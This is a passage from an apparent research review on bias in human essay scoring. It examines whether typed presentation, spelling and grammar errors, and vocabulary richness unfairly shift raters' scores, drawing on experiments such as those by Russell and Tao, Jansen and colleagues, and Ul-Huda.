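| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The separate scales help show whether the lower scores are fair. If print only exposes errors that handwriting had hidden, a lower conventions score may be more accurate than the original. In grade 8, the combined conventions score fell from 6.9 to 6.0 in the single-spaced version. But the topic development score also fell, from 9.2 to 7.9, and nothing in the rubric justified marking down an essay's ideas because its misspellings were easier to see. The two drops were similar in size relative to the usual spread of scores.

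### When copying itself lowers the score

A typist may introduce mistakes when copying an essay, so a typed copy can differ from the original in more than appearance. Wolfe and colleagues found evidence of this in a study for American College Testing, the company behind the ACT admission test. They collected essays from 157 tenth graders, 80 of whom had chosen to write by hand and 77 on a word processor. Like the ETS researchers, they typed the handwritten essays and copied the word-processed ones by hand.

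The copies scored lower both ways. On a six-point scale, essays that students had written by hand averaged 3.50 in the original and 3.27 when typed. Essays that students had typed averaged 4.10 in the original and 3.83 when copied by hand. Suppose that copying an essay costs *c* points and that appearing in print rather than handwriting costs *t* points. Typing up a handwritten essay then costs both, while copying a typed essay by hand costs *c* but saves *t*:

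*c* + *t* = 0.23

*c* − *t* = 0.27

Adding the equations gives *c* = 0.25, and subtracting them gives *t* = −0.02. If copying lowers scores equally in both directions, the essays lost a quarter of a point from being copied and essentially nothing from being in print. Experts who compared the versions found an average of two new errors in each copy they reviewed. The copies also looked shorter than the originals, and some of the handwritten copies looked sloppy.

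The meta-analysis includes only the typed copies of handwritten essays from this study, and counts their lower scores as a typed-text penalty of 0.27. The study provides no evidence of such a penalty when the handwritten copies of typed essays are also included.

Copying errors are unlikely to explain the other main results. Russell and Tao checked every typed essay against the original twice, and a third check of 3,524 words found only three mistakes, two of them misspellings that the typist had corrected. At ETS, typed essays scored higher when someone copied them by hand, whereas damage from copying would have lowered their scores. However, Wolfe and colleagues report that the ETS copyists left out obvious typing errors, so slightly cleaner text may explain some of that gain.

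### Why print might cost marks

The best-supported explanation is that errors stand out more in print. Russell and Tao had two readers mark the problems they noticed in 30 eighth-grade essays. Each reader saw half of the essays in handwriting and half in print. The readers found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in print and 4.7 in handwriting, although both versions contained the same errors. They also marked confusing passages more often in print, about one per essay compared with one in every four handwritten essays. The reason for this second difference is less obvious. Readers of handwriting may give the writer the benefit of the doubt, or may be too busy making out the words to notice the confusion.

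Wolfe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with similar results. In 1972, Marshall asked history teachers to judge the content of essays that varied in legibility and in errors. Errors lowered the grades of typed essays but had no systematic effect on handwritten ones. Typed essays without errors got higher grades than handwritten essays.

Russell and Tao tested the explanation more directly in a second study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (2004), in which eight raters scored 60 eighth-grade essays, each in four formats. The average total was 15.3 for the handwritten essays, 14.0 for the typed ones and 14.8 for typed ones with the spelling corrected. Correcting the spelling closed about two-thirds of the gap, but the improvement was not statistically significant, so Russell and Tao concluded that spelling explains only a fraction of the penalty at best. The remaining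 difference wasn't significant either, so spelling could explain very little of the gap or nearly all of it.

Correcting the spelling removed the whole gap in conventions scores but only about 40 percent of the gap in topic development scores. The corrected essays had fewer errors than the handwritten ones but scored about the same for conventions, which suggests that errors alone don't explain the gap.

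A fourth version used a font that imitates handwriting, and its average score of 15.8 was slightly higher than that of the real handwriting. The font may have raised scores by discouraging careful reading, which would have hidden errors much as poor handwriting can. Four of the eight raters complained that it was very hard to read or tired their eyes, and one admitted to scanning for "predictable features". Alternatively, a more personal look might make raters kinder.

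Raters may also expect more of a typed essay. Teachers in the first study told Russell and Tao that their own students usually wrote drafts by hand and typed the final version, so a typed essay with mistakes looked badly proofread. Four raters felt closer to the writer when they could see the handwriting, and one took crossings-out as a sign that students had "really tried hard". These comments are weaker evidence than the scores, because none of the raters had at first reported using different standards. They gave these explanations after Russell and Tao told them about the typed-text penalty and asked what might cause it.

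The ETS researchers suspected that typed essays score lower partly because they look shorter. This would fit the SAT data, in which essays that reached a second page scored higher than others with the same number of words. When the ETS researchers double-spaced the typed essays in their second experiment, the gap between typed and handwritten essays shrank, but they had also changed the raters' training. Russell and Tao changed only the format, using double spacing and larger type, and found no consistent benefit. In grade 10, the double-spaced version scored almost a point lower than the single-spaced one. In their second study, Russell and Tao removed the gap entirely by warning raters about it. The change in training is therefore the more likely reason the gap shrank at ETS.

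### The Massachusetts estimate

Students who type an exam also compose it differently, and this can raise their scores. Using 1999 Massachusetts test results from one school district, Russell and Plati (2000, cited in Russell and Tao) estimated that 19 percent of fourth graders rated "Needs Improvement" would move up to "Proficient" if they typed the test, and 5 percent of those already rated "Proficient" would move up to "Advanced".

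This estimate describes what would happen if students used to writing on computers no longer had to take the test by hand. It does not measure how the look of the page affects a rater. In three studies by Russell and his colleagues, such students did 0.4 to just over 1.0 standard deviations better on a computer, while students who typed slowly did worse.

A fast typist who takes an exam on a computer may write a better essay but lose some of the benefit because raters score typed text more harshly. Comparing the average scores of students who type and students who write by hand shows only the combined result of these two effects. Isolating the raters' effect requires an experiment in which they score the same essays in typed and handwritten form.

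The effect on composing may be especially strong in some languages. Coss (2025), in *Are We Testing What We Think We Are?*, had 60 university students of Chinese write one text by hand and type another. They wrote more and scored higher when typing, even after Coss adjusted for their proficiency and writing habits. Coss suggests that the two tasks may measure different abilities.

### Exams on paper and on screen

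Students can increasingly choose whether to handwrite or type their exams. Alberta began offering this choice for graduation exams in the 1990s, and the share of students who typed rose from 6.7 percent in 1996 to 24.5 percent in 2000. If raters still penalize typed essays, students who type will get lower scores for the same work. Most of the evidence, though, comes from a time when typed school essays were unusual.

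Lestari (2024), in *Does Typing or Handwriting Exam Responses Make Any Difference?*, reviewed 47 studies for Cambridge University Press & Assessment. When raters saw the same essays in both forms, the handwritten versions generally scored higher, although two research teams found no meaningful difference. Lestari warns that most of these comparisons are at least 20 years old and that markers' expectations of typed work may have changed since.

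Two results in the review suggest that the penalty depends on the essay. Brown (2003) studied essays from IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad, and found that handwritten essays had the largest scoring advantage over printed ones when the handwriting was hard to read. This seems to contradict the experiments in which poor handwriting lowered scores. Perhaps raters of a language test have many errors to find, and illegible handwriting hides them, whereas the earlier raters were mostly judging the content of average or better papers. Students with illegible handwriting may also make more errors, which would be easier to see in print.

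In Sweedler-Brown (1991), typing lowered the scores of essays that had done well in handwriting but not of those that had done badly. Chance may explain this difference. An essay with a high first score is more likely than average to have had a generous rater, so its next score will tend to be lower in any format. A low-scoring essay's next score will tend to be higher, which would hide a penalty for typing.

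The strongest newer evidence goes against a general penalty for typed text. Canz, Hoffmann and Kania (2020), in *Presentation-Mode Effects in Large-Scale Writing Assessments*, had teams of raters score 430 essays by German students at the end of lower secondary school, both in the original handwriting and in typed copies. This was more than five times as many essays as in any of the seven comparisons in the meta-analysis. The typed copies scored higher, by an amount that varied with text quality, grammatical errors and the kind of writing. Flaws introduced in copying can't explain this result, since they would have lowered the typed scores.

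Canz and colleagues argue that such factors determine the direction of the effect as well as its size. This would explain many of the earlier findings. Typed text is easier to read, which should raise scores, but it also makes errors easier to see and may raise expectations. The net effect could depend on how bad the handwriting is, how many errors the essay contains and how much polish the raters are used to seeing. The German result may also reflect a generation of raters used to typed text, but a single study from another country and language can't separate that from the other differences.

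*On-Screen Assessment and Mode Effects* (Dodds, El Masri and Stratton, 2025), a review for Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, cites 78 empirical studies of on-screen and paper tests, only ten of which used live exams that counted toward a result. It repeats an earlier reviewer's conclusion that typed scripts often look shorter and face higher expectations, but that there is no clear, systematic difference between their marks and those of handwritten scripts. *Making Sense of Mode Effects* (Sweiry, 2025), another Ofqual review, adds that many studies of essays are hard to interpret, in some cases because raters saw each essay only in the form in which the student wrote it.

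The same difficulty affects *A Comparability Study of Handwritten Versus Typed Responses in High-Stakes English Language Writing Tests*, a large comparison of English exams from 2019 to 2022. Stoukou, Papargyris and Coniam found small differences between candidates who typed and those who wrote by hand. That is reassuring about the overall result, but better composing and harsher marking could still be canceling each other out.

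Exam boards that offer both handwritten and typed exams now treat marking as a possible source of unfairness. Cambridge Assessment's *Handwriting Versus Typing Exam Scripts* recommends warning markers about presentation bias, and Cambridge plans to train them on digital exams alongside paper ones. Its markers use the same on-screen system for both. Showing handwritten pages on a screen is unlikely to remove any bias, because the handwriting remains visible. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found that scoring on a screen rather than on paper made no difference to scores, and that handwritten essays still scored slightly higher than typed ones.

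## Spelling, punctuation and grammar errors

Errors provide the clearest test of a halo effect in essay scoring, because researchers can vary them without changing the argument and can tell raters to ignore them. If raters still give lower scores to essays with more errors, they do so despite that instruction.

In ordinary scoring, a rater who takes errors as a sign of a weaker writer will often be right. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015) found that higher-scoring essays had fewer misspellings on both the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. Raters marking misspelled essays down may explain part of this pattern.

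### Raters told to judge only the content

Scannell and Marshall (1966), in *The Effect of Selected Composition Errors on Grades Assigned to Essay Examinations*, worried that grades on exams meant to test knowledge of a subject also reflected students' English. They prepared versions of a history essay that differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and asked raters to judge the content alone. Versions with errors still got lower grades. Marshall (1967) found the same in a similar experiment with 150 teachers.

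Graham and colleagues included both experiments in the meta-analysis described in the previous section. Marshall and Powers (1969) and Chase (1968) also asked raters to judge content alone. In the other experiments, by Freedman (1979), Yeh (1998) and Russell and Tao, raters scored the quality of the writing. The table gives the penalty in each experiment in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Raters | Spelling: words misspelled | Spelling penalty | Grammar: change made | Grammar penalty |
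|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scannell and Marshall | 66 trainee teachers | 3% | 0.59 | 10 errors | 0.48 |
| Marshall | 150 teachers | 5% | 0.50 | 18 errors | 0.49 |
| Marshall and Powers | 70 trainee teachers | 5% | 0.32 | 18 errors | 1.00 |
| Chase | 64 trainee teachers | 13% | −0.03 | – | – |
| Russell and Tao | 8 trained teachers | Students' own errors | 0.32 | – | – |
| Freedman | 12 trained instructors | – | – | Weaker version | 0.24 |
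| Yeh | 8 teachers | – | – | Incorrect conventions | 0.77 |

The pooled penalty is 0.38 for spelling errors (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.56) and 0.56 for grammar errors (0.36 to 0.77). Spelling errors would lower a median essay to about the 35th percentile, and grammar errors would lower it to about the 29th.

These averages include some raters who could fairly deduct points for errors. In the experiments that asked raters to judge content alone, the average penalty, weighted by each experiment's number of raters, was 0.38 for spelling and 0.61 for grammar. A broad idea of good writing therefore doesn't fully explain the penalty. Difficulty following the text is unlikely to explain it either, since a reader can easily follow an essay with one misspelled word in 20.

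The evidence is narrower than the total of seven experiments suggests. Marshall worked on three of them, all more than 50 years old, and those three supplied 286 of the 358 raters in the spelling comparisons and 286 of the 306 in the grammar comparisons. The seven do not include Marshall's 1972 experiment, in which errors had no systematic effect on the grades of handwritten essays. Graham and colleagues also excluded five papers on presentation effects because they lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size. If researchers were more likely to leave out those statistics when they found no effect, the pooled averages are somewhat too high.

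### Kinds of error and the search for a threshold

Grammar errors appear to lower scores more than spelling errors in the pooled figures, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the three experiments that tested both kinds of error disagree. Scannell and Marshall found a slightly larger penalty for spelling, and Marshall found almost no difference. Only Marshall and Powers found a much larger penalty for grammar.

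Even a clear difference between the effects of spelling and grammar errors would be hard to interpret, because nobody has matched the number of each. An essay with 5 percent of its words misspelled may have more or fewer mistakes than one with 18 grammar errors, depending on its length. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of each, or errors that readers find equally noticeable. The effect of punctuation is even less clear, because Graham and colleagues did not estimate it separately.

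It is also unclear how many errors a writer can make before the score suffers. Jansen and colleagues summarize the two early experiments as showing that essays with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower content grades than essays with three or fewer, which might suggest that raters forgive the first few. But Graham and colleagues calculated a penalty of 0.59 from Scannell and Marshall by comparing an essay with 3 percent of its words misspelled to one with no misspellings. If that figure is right, three errors per 100 words are enough to lower the score.

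The spelling penalty does not grow with the error rate. It is largest at 3 percent and disappears at 13 percent, the rate in Chase's experiment. Sampling error can account for most of the variation among the five spelling estimates. With 64 raters, Chase's estimate could be off by about half a standard deviation in either direction. The texts also differed between experiments, so the error rate was not the only thing that changed.

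Graham and colleagues conclude that no study had established the error rate at which the penalty begins, or tested whether it appears when only 1 or 2 percent of words are misspelled. A researcher could prepare versions of one text with zero, one, two, four and eight errors per 100 words and give each version to a separate group of raters. A steady decline would mean that every error lowers the score, while a sudden drop would point to a threshold. The answer might differ between print and handwriting, since errors stand out more in print.

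### A rubric that gives errors ten points

In principle, a rubric could limit how much errors affect the total score by grading them separately, for only a few points. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tried this with education and business students. Many of the education students already worked as teachers. The rubric gave only 10 of its 100 points to writing mechanics and the rest to organization, argument, understanding of globalization, and support and citation of sources.

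Each rater graded one of two answers to an exam question on globalization, first without the rubric and then with it. One was polished prose adapted from professional writers, but it did not fully address the question and cited no sources. The other covered every part of the question and included references, but Rezaei and Lovorn had inserted 20 errors, such as "egzisted" and "iconomy". The researchers expected the rubric to favor the complete answer.

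| Raters | Answer | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Polished but incomplete | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education | Complete but with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business | Polished but incomplete | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business | Complete but with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

The rubric made raters stricter about both answers, but it did not help the complete one. Among education students, the polished answer's lead grew from almost 7 points to 9.5 with the rubric. Among business students, the complete answer's lead of about 5 points nearly disappeared. Raters also disagreed more when they used the rubric, with the standard deviation of scores rising from between 10 and 13 points to between 14 and 15.

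When Rezaei and Lovorn asked for reasons, several raters treated the errors as a sign of character and argued that a student who had not bothered to run a spell check deserved a poor grade. The polished answer seems to have benefited from its clean writing. Raters gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 points for support and citation, although it had no citations, and gave the complete answer only 9.3. Some of the 8.7 points may have been for support, which the same criterion covers. Careless scoring may also have played a part, since at least one rater gave 22 points when the maximum was 15.

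The experiment is weaker evidence of a halo than it first appears, because it compared two different essays. Rezaei and Lovorn argue that errors were the only problem with the complete answer, but a rater could also fairly deduct points for organization. Parts of that answer read like pasted notes, and its section on information technology ends with a list of fads and events from Pokémon to the Olympic Games. The polished answer did discuss some of the social and political effects that the question asked about. Jansen and colleagues say the teachers in the experiment were told to assess only content, but Rezaei and Lovorn describe no such instruction.

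The numbers of raters are also inconsistent. Rezaei and Lovorn report 326 participants, but their four groups add up to 336, and the scores for separate criteria come from 467 people. The extra 131 all graded the polished answer. Under the rubric, the polished answer leads by 9.4 points when they are included, but by only about 4 in the original four groups. Having raters score the complete answer without its 20 errors would have shown how much the errors themselves lowered its score.

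### The same errors on eight scales

Jansen and colleagues made that kind of comparison. In the first of their two experiments, introduced at the beginning, the 51 trainee teachers scored four essays by students who had been learning English for five years. Two essays were strong, and two were weak enough that every expert consulted had failed them. All were about 450 words long, so a rate of one error per 100 words meant about five errors, and a rate of seven per 100 meant about 32. The researchers took these rates from the averages for strong and weak essays in their collection to keep the number of errors realistic.

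The trainees first gave each essay a holistic score of up to 6, then scored it on seven analytic scales of up to 4 each. The last column of the table shows the gap between their scores for the strong and weak essays, to help readers judge the size of each drop.

| Scale | Few errors | Many errors | Drop | Strong minus weak essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 3.99 | 3.32 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
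| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

The errors lowered every average score. The drop was more than a third of the difference between a strong essay and a failing one for paragraph organization, and about a quarter for support of arguments. The trainees penalized errors about as much in strong essays as in weak ones.

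The published table marks all eight drops as significant at the 0.001 level, but Jansen and colleagues write that errors did not affect the scale for introductions and conclusions. The test statistic supports this (*F* = 1.80), since a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five if errors had no effect. The drop for support of arguments only just reaches the usual 0.05 level (*F* = 4.14). The results for paragraph organization and task completion are stronger but also fall short of the 0.001 level.

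Two of the published effect sizes also appear to be swapped. The averages and standard deviations imply a *d* of 1.10 for grammar and 0.86 for vocabulary, but the table reverses them. Neither figure is comparable with the pooled penalty of 0.38, because each trainee's score is an average over two essays. These averages vary less than single scores, so the same drop produces a larger *d*.

### Which drops are halo effects

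Jansen and colleagues consider it correct for the holistic score and the spelling and punctuation score to fall as errors increase. They count a drop on any of the other six scales as a halo effect, though a rater could reasonably defend lowering the score on some of them.

Grammar is the most doubtful case. Jansen and colleagues combined spelling errors with punctuation errors, including missing full stops. Many teachers see two sentences run together without a full stop as a mistake in sentence structure, which belongs under grammar. But the researchers' examples are mostly misspellings like "conected" and "correkt", which have no bearing on grammar. Part of the drop of 0.58 may be fair, but probably not all of it.

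A misspelling can fairly lower a score for command of vocabulary, because knowing a word usually includes knowing how to spell it. It may also leave a reader unsure which word the student meant. But the scale in this experiment covered only whether the vocabulary was sophisticated, varied or repetitive. Under that wording, the drop of 0.43 in the vocabulary score is hard to justify, because a student who writes "midication" has used the same word as one who writes "medication".

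The task-completion scale asked whether the text followed "the conventions of an argumentative essay", by which the researchers meant the essay's form. But in school rubrics like those of New York and Massachusetts, "conventions" means spelling, punctuation and grammar. Some trainees may have read the word that way and deducted points for errors, in which case clearer wording would remove part of the effect.

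The drop of 0.32 for paragraph organization cannot be defended this way, because a misspelled word does not change the order of ideas in a paragraph. The drop is also too large to attribute to chance, which makes it the experiment's best evidence of a halo. The drop for support of arguments is just as hard to defend, but it is less certain because it is smaller and barely significant.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that the scale for introductions and conclusions was unaffected by errors because trainees could look for specific parts of the text. The data do not really support treating this scale as an exception. Its drop of 0.17 is almost the same as the 0.20 for support of arguments, and the result is compatible with a true drop of up to about 0.4. In their second experiment, which tested a warning about spelling, errors lowered scores on this scale too.

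The order of scoring may have enlarged all of these effects. Every trainee gave the holistic score first, and that score was supposed to reflect errors. A trainee who had just given an essay a 3 overall might hesitate to give it a 4 for organization. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the order. Doing so would have let them check whether the halo shrinks when raters score organization first.

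A drop of a fifth or a third of a point may not change a final grade, but students and teachers also use the separate scores as feedback. Jansen and colleagues point out that this feedback is misleading if poor spelling leads a teacher to call a sound argument weak. The student may then rewrite the argument unnecessarily, and the teacher may plan lessons around the wrong problem.

### Trained and experienced raters

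Most of the raters so far had no special training in scoring. The smallest grammar penalty in the meta-analysis, 0.24, comes from trained raters. Freedman had 12 college instructors score eight essays, each in a version with stronger grammar and one with weaker grammar. This is weak evidence that trained raters are better at separating errors from content, because the estimate is very imprecise with so few raters and the weaker versions may have contained fewer errors than those in other experiments. The instructors were also scoring the quality of the writing, so some penalty was appropriate.

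Experiments with separate scores for content and organization are more informative. Jansen and colleagues describe two, by Rafoth and Rubin (1984) and Sweedler-Brown (1993), that varied the number of errors in university students' essays. Raters scored content, organization, grammar and overall quality, and errors lowered every score in both experiments. Jansen and colleagues describe these raters as professionals, unlike their own trainees, so even professionals evidently do not always judge content and organization independently of errors.

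Experience could even increase the halo effect, because a rater who notices more errors has more opportunity to let them influence other scores. Barkaoui's experienced raters paid more attention to linguistic accuracy than the novices did, but this is not evidence of a halo, because the raters gave holistic scores, which accuracy can fairly affect. Jansen and colleagues knew of no study showing that experienced teachers and trainees judge student texts differently, and they call for the same experiment with experienced teachers.

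### Learners who misspell the most

Seven errors per 100 words is far more than most typed work contains when students have a spell checker. Juffs and Naismith (2025), in *Identifying and analyzing noisy spelling errors in a second language corpus*, counted misspellings in 5,774 texts from an English program at the University of Pittsburgh. In about 79 percent of them, the rate rounded to zero errors per 100 words. The true error rate is somewhat higher because the software could not detect misspellings that were real words, such as "hem" for "him". The halo effect of spelling may therefore be small for most typed essays but large for a few.

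Spelling errors were spread unevenly among learners at the low-intermediate level, where 61 percent of texts by Arabic speakers had a spelling error rate that rounded to zero, compared with 77 percent of texts by Chinese speakers. At the highest level, the figures were almost equal, at 85 and 84 percent. Juffs and Naismith found that some Arabic speakers' texts had exceptionally many errors. They suspect that these texts could give human raters a poor impression of the whole group, but they did not test this. If they are right, Arabic speakers could lose marks for content because of a difficulty with English spelling.

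A spell checker doesn't fully solve the problem. Juffs and Naismith found misspellings that seemed to follow the sounds of the writer's first language, such as "laptob" from Arabic speakers, whose language has no *p*, and "toraditional" from Japanese speakers. They suggest that a student who is unsure how an English word sounds will find it harder to choose the right correction from the checker's list.

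## Sophisticated and varied vocabulary

Under most rubrics, raters should reward good vocabulary, so a higher score for richer words is often correct. The TOEFL's official guide includes "appropriate and precise use of grammar and vocabulary" in the overall quality that raters score, and IELTS examiners give vocabulary one of their four analytic scores. The effect goes beyond the rubric if the same words also raise scores for grammar, structure or content. An experiment that collects only holistic scores can't test for this, because a holistic score should rise with better vocabulary and nobody has defined by how much.

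### Measuring rarity and variety

Researchers distinguish lexical sophistication, which is how uncommon or specialized a text's words are, from lexical diversity, which is how many different words the text uses for its length. "Exemplary teachers deliver exemplary lessons" is more sophisticated than "Good teachers give good lessons", but the two sentences are equally diverse because each uses four different words out of five.

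To measure sophistication, a program looks up each word's frequency or range in a large collection of texts and averages the results. Frequency is how often the word occurs, and range is how many different texts or contexts it occurs in. A word like "hemoglobin" can be fairly frequent but have a narrow range, because medical writers use it often and other people rarely use it.

The simplest measure of diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words, which gives 0.8 for both sentences above. This ratio falls as a text grows, because the writer increasingly reuses words such as "the", "is" and the vocabulary of the topic. Suppose a student's first 100 words include 70 different ones, and the next 100 add 45 more. The ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.58, although the student's style has not changed. Long essays therefore look repetitive by this measure, and because they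 also tend to get higher scores, the ratio can hide a real link between variety and scores.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) largely avoids this problem. A program reads the text from the beginning and updates the ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to a set value, usually 0.72, the program starts again from the next word. MTLD is the average length of these stretches, calculated once forward and once backward. An MTLD of 65 means the ratio takes about 65 words, on average, to fall that far. A longer text contains more stretches, but not necessarily longer ones.

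Essays with richer vocabulary generally get higher scores, though the link is moderate. Naismith and Juffs (2025), in *The impact of collocational proficiency features on expert ratings of L2 English*, cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of about 0.30 between lexical complexity and writing performance in a second language. Appel and Arias (2023), in *Automated Measures of Lexical Sophistication*, calculated 484 measures for 589 essays from a Canadian test of academic English. Their final model explained 36 percent of the variance in scores with four predictors, but one of those predictors was essay length. The other three reflected how quickly people recognize a word, how quickly they read it aloud, and how common similarly spelled words are. Neither word frequency nor range was in the final model.

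Essays with more varied vocabulary also tend to use rarer words. *Does Lexical Frequency affect rater judgement of essays?* (Ul-Huda, 2019) summarizes two correlational studies that found correlations of 0.44 and 0.51 between variety and rarity. To find out which of these raters respond to, an experiment must change them separately.

### Higher scores for grammar and structure

*The Influence of Lexical Features on Teacher Judgements of ESL Argumentative Essays* (2019) is the most direct test of a vocabulary halo. Vögelin, Jansen and colleagues, who later ran the spelling experiments described in the previous section, had 37 trainee English teachers in Switzerland score four learner essays, two strong and two weak. Each essay had one version with rich vocabulary and one with plain vocabulary. The researchers used software to control lexical diversity, with measures including MTLD, and sophistication,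 which they measured by range. No trainee saw both versions of the same essay.

The versions with richer vocabulary got higher scores for vocabulary, as they should, and also for overall quality, grammar, and the introduction and conclusion. The effect on the vocabulary score was large (η² = 0.35, where η² is the share of variation in scores attributed to the change in vocabulary). The effect on overall quality was much smaller (η² = 0.11) and, with 37 raters, only just significant.

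The result for introductions and conclusions is the better evidence of a halo, because an essay can state its aim and return to it at the end equally well in plain words. Grammar is harder to separate from vocabulary, since a rarer verb may need a more difficult construction, and a rater could fairly give credit for handling it. Ruegg, Fritz and Holland (2011), in *Rater Sensitivity to Qualities of Lexis in Writing*, questioned whether the two should have separate scales. In the 140 timed essays they studied, vocabulary scores rose with grammar scores and fell with errors in word use, but had no significant link with the diversity or rarity of the words. Raters may have let their view of the grammar influence the vocabulary score, or the two scales may partly measure the same ability.

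Vögelin and colleagues gave every essay both a rich and a plain vocabulary version, so their comparison includes the same strong and weak essays on each side. Ul-Huda is therefore mistaken to object that, because the strong essays scored higher than the weak ones, nobody can tell whether vocabulary or general quality produced the high scores. Ul-Huda is right, though, that the experiment can't show whether diversity or sophistication mattered, because the two were changed together.

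Teachers' written comments show a similar pattern. In a related 2018 experiment, summarized by Ul-Huda, Vögelin and colleagues varied both vocabulary and spelling. Teachers commented more positively on the grammar of texts with richer vocabulary, and more negatively on the grammar and vocabulary of texts with more misspellings. Vögelin reports strong effects of vocabulary on other analytic criteria, and similar effects of essay organization, in a dissertation covering four studies of how teachers assess learners' essays.

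### Rarer words and unchanged scores

Ul-Huda tried to isolate the effect of rare words by changing their number while holding diversity constant. Ul-Huda took a TOEFL essay that had scored 3 out of 5, made a version with common words, and then replaced 42 of that version's 179 content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with rarer synonyms. For example, "basis" became "foundation" and "respected" became "esteemed". Three experienced teachers of English checked that both versions meant the same and could pass for a learner's work.

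Sixteen raters used the TOEFL's holistic rubric to score both versions, which were mixed in with seven other essays. Ul-Huda dropped two raters from the analysis, one of whom had given the version with rarer words a 0 for plagiarism. The table compares the two versions, with scores from the remaining 14 raters.

| | Common words | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 347 | 347 |
| Diversity (MTLD) | 65.3 | 65.3 |
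| Average frequency of content words | 1,070 | 1,004 |
| Words among the 1,000 most common word families | 87% | 81% |
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The difference in scores was not significant (*p* = 0.70), but this is weak evidence that rarity has no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the individual scores, runs from about 0.3 points in favor of the common words to almost 0.5 in favor of the rarer ones. Since the scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the pooled spelling penalty of 0.38.

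Reading nearly the same essay twice also disturbed the scoring. Five of the 14 raters gave the version with rarer words a lower score, and all five mentioned noticing the resemblance, while none of the seven who gave it a higher score did. Comments from at least four of the five show that they read the version with rarer words first, so they gave the higher score to the copy they read second, perhaps because the essay was easier to follow by then. Ul-Huda had half of the raters read each version first, which should roughly balance any preference for the second copy. Such a preference would still add noise to the scores and make an effect of vocabulary harder to detect. Ul-Huda recommends repeating the experiment with separate groups of raters.

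The change in vocabulary was also modest. Average word frequency fell by 6 percent, and eight words in the rarer version came from outside the 3,000 most common word families. A word like "foundation" is unlikely to impress a rater. Of the 133 points that raters made in their comments, 86 percent were about something other than vocabulary. Two raters correctly criticized the common version for its plain vocabulary, but another praised the same version for its academic vocabulary.

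Fritz and Ruegg (2013) is the only experiment to vary diversity and sophistication separately, and neither had a significant effect on the vocabulary score, though accuracy did. The researchers altered 32 content words in one learner's essay to produce 27 versions, covering every combination of low, medium and high accuracy, diversity and sophistication. Twenty-seven experienced raters each scored three versions among other essays. The results don't support another possible explanation for why Vögelin and colleagues found an effect and Ul-Huda didn't, which is that diversity matters more to raters than rarity.

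### Words that don't fit

Fritz and Ruegg's result may reflect how strange their versions sounded. In the essay meant to have the best vocabulary, the student writes that "meats fortify our hemoglobin and support our anatomy". Ul-Huda points out that someone who knew these words would be unlikely to use them this way. Some raters gave the altered essays a 0, perhaps because they suspected cheating. Average scores rose from low to medium sophistication and fell from medium to high. The trend was not significant, but raters might well reward better words up to the point where they sound forced.

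In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested how readers respond to needlessly complex words. In one experiment, he replaced words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers judged the applicants less favorably as the language became more complex. This may only show that a thesaurus is a bad guide to usage, since the longest synonym often has a slightly different meaning. Another experiment largely avoids this problem. When he replaced long words in real dissertation abstracts with shorter ones, readers rated the authors as more intelligent. Readers also thought less of an author when they read a more complex translation of the same passage by Descartes.

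Oppenheimer's readers were mostly students giving general impressions, not raters applying a rubric that rewards vocabulary. The texts also differed in their starting vocabulary. The learner's original essay in Ul-Huda's study used "good" nine times, so rarer words could improve it, whereas a dissertation abstract may already have too many. Both kinds of result are therefore consistent with raters preferring precise words that suit the text.

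Correlational studies of learners' essays also suggest that using words correctly matters more than choosing rare ones. In a 1995 study by Engber, which Ul-Huda describes, scores correlated more strongly with the variety of correctly used words than with variety in general. Xie (2015) found that learners who risked rarer words got lower scores, but these learners also made the most errors.

Most of this evidence comes from essays by language learners, and it may not apply to people writing in their first language. *Rating written performance* compares short argumentative essays by 71 learners of Italian or Dutch with essays by 35 native writers. Raters tended to judge the learners' language as more complex when its lexical diversity was higher, but this was hardly true of the native writers' texts. The native group was smaller and its members probably differed less in vocabulary, which would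 make a correlation harder to find.

### Evidence from examiners and experienced teachers

The best evidence on trained raters comes from Naismith and Juffs, who recruited 47 current or former IELTS examiners. They adjusted three essays, ranging from intermediate to advanced, to 250 words each, then made ten versions of each by changing up to about 12 percent of the words. Each examiner scored one essay at each level on the four IELTS scales: vocabulary, grammar, coherence, and how well the essay responded to the task.

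Essay versions with rarer words got higher vocabulary scores. The gain was slightly larger when the rare word was part of a collocation, a familiar combination such as "sheer motivation". Most of the gain came from moving beyond the 2,000 most common words, as in changing "good example" to "concrete example". Using words outside the 9,000 most common brought no significant further gain. Adding six wrong combinations, such as "positive school", did not significantly lower scores, although examiners often criticized such errors in their comments.

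This result makes it more likely that Ul-Huda's finding was due to the weak manipulation. Ul-Huda also changed about 12 percent of the essay's words, but mostly to words that are still common, while Naismith and Juffs used much rarer ones. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because Naismith and Juffs's examiners also had a separate vocabulary scale to draw their attention to word choice, whereas Ul-Huda's raters gave only a holistic score.

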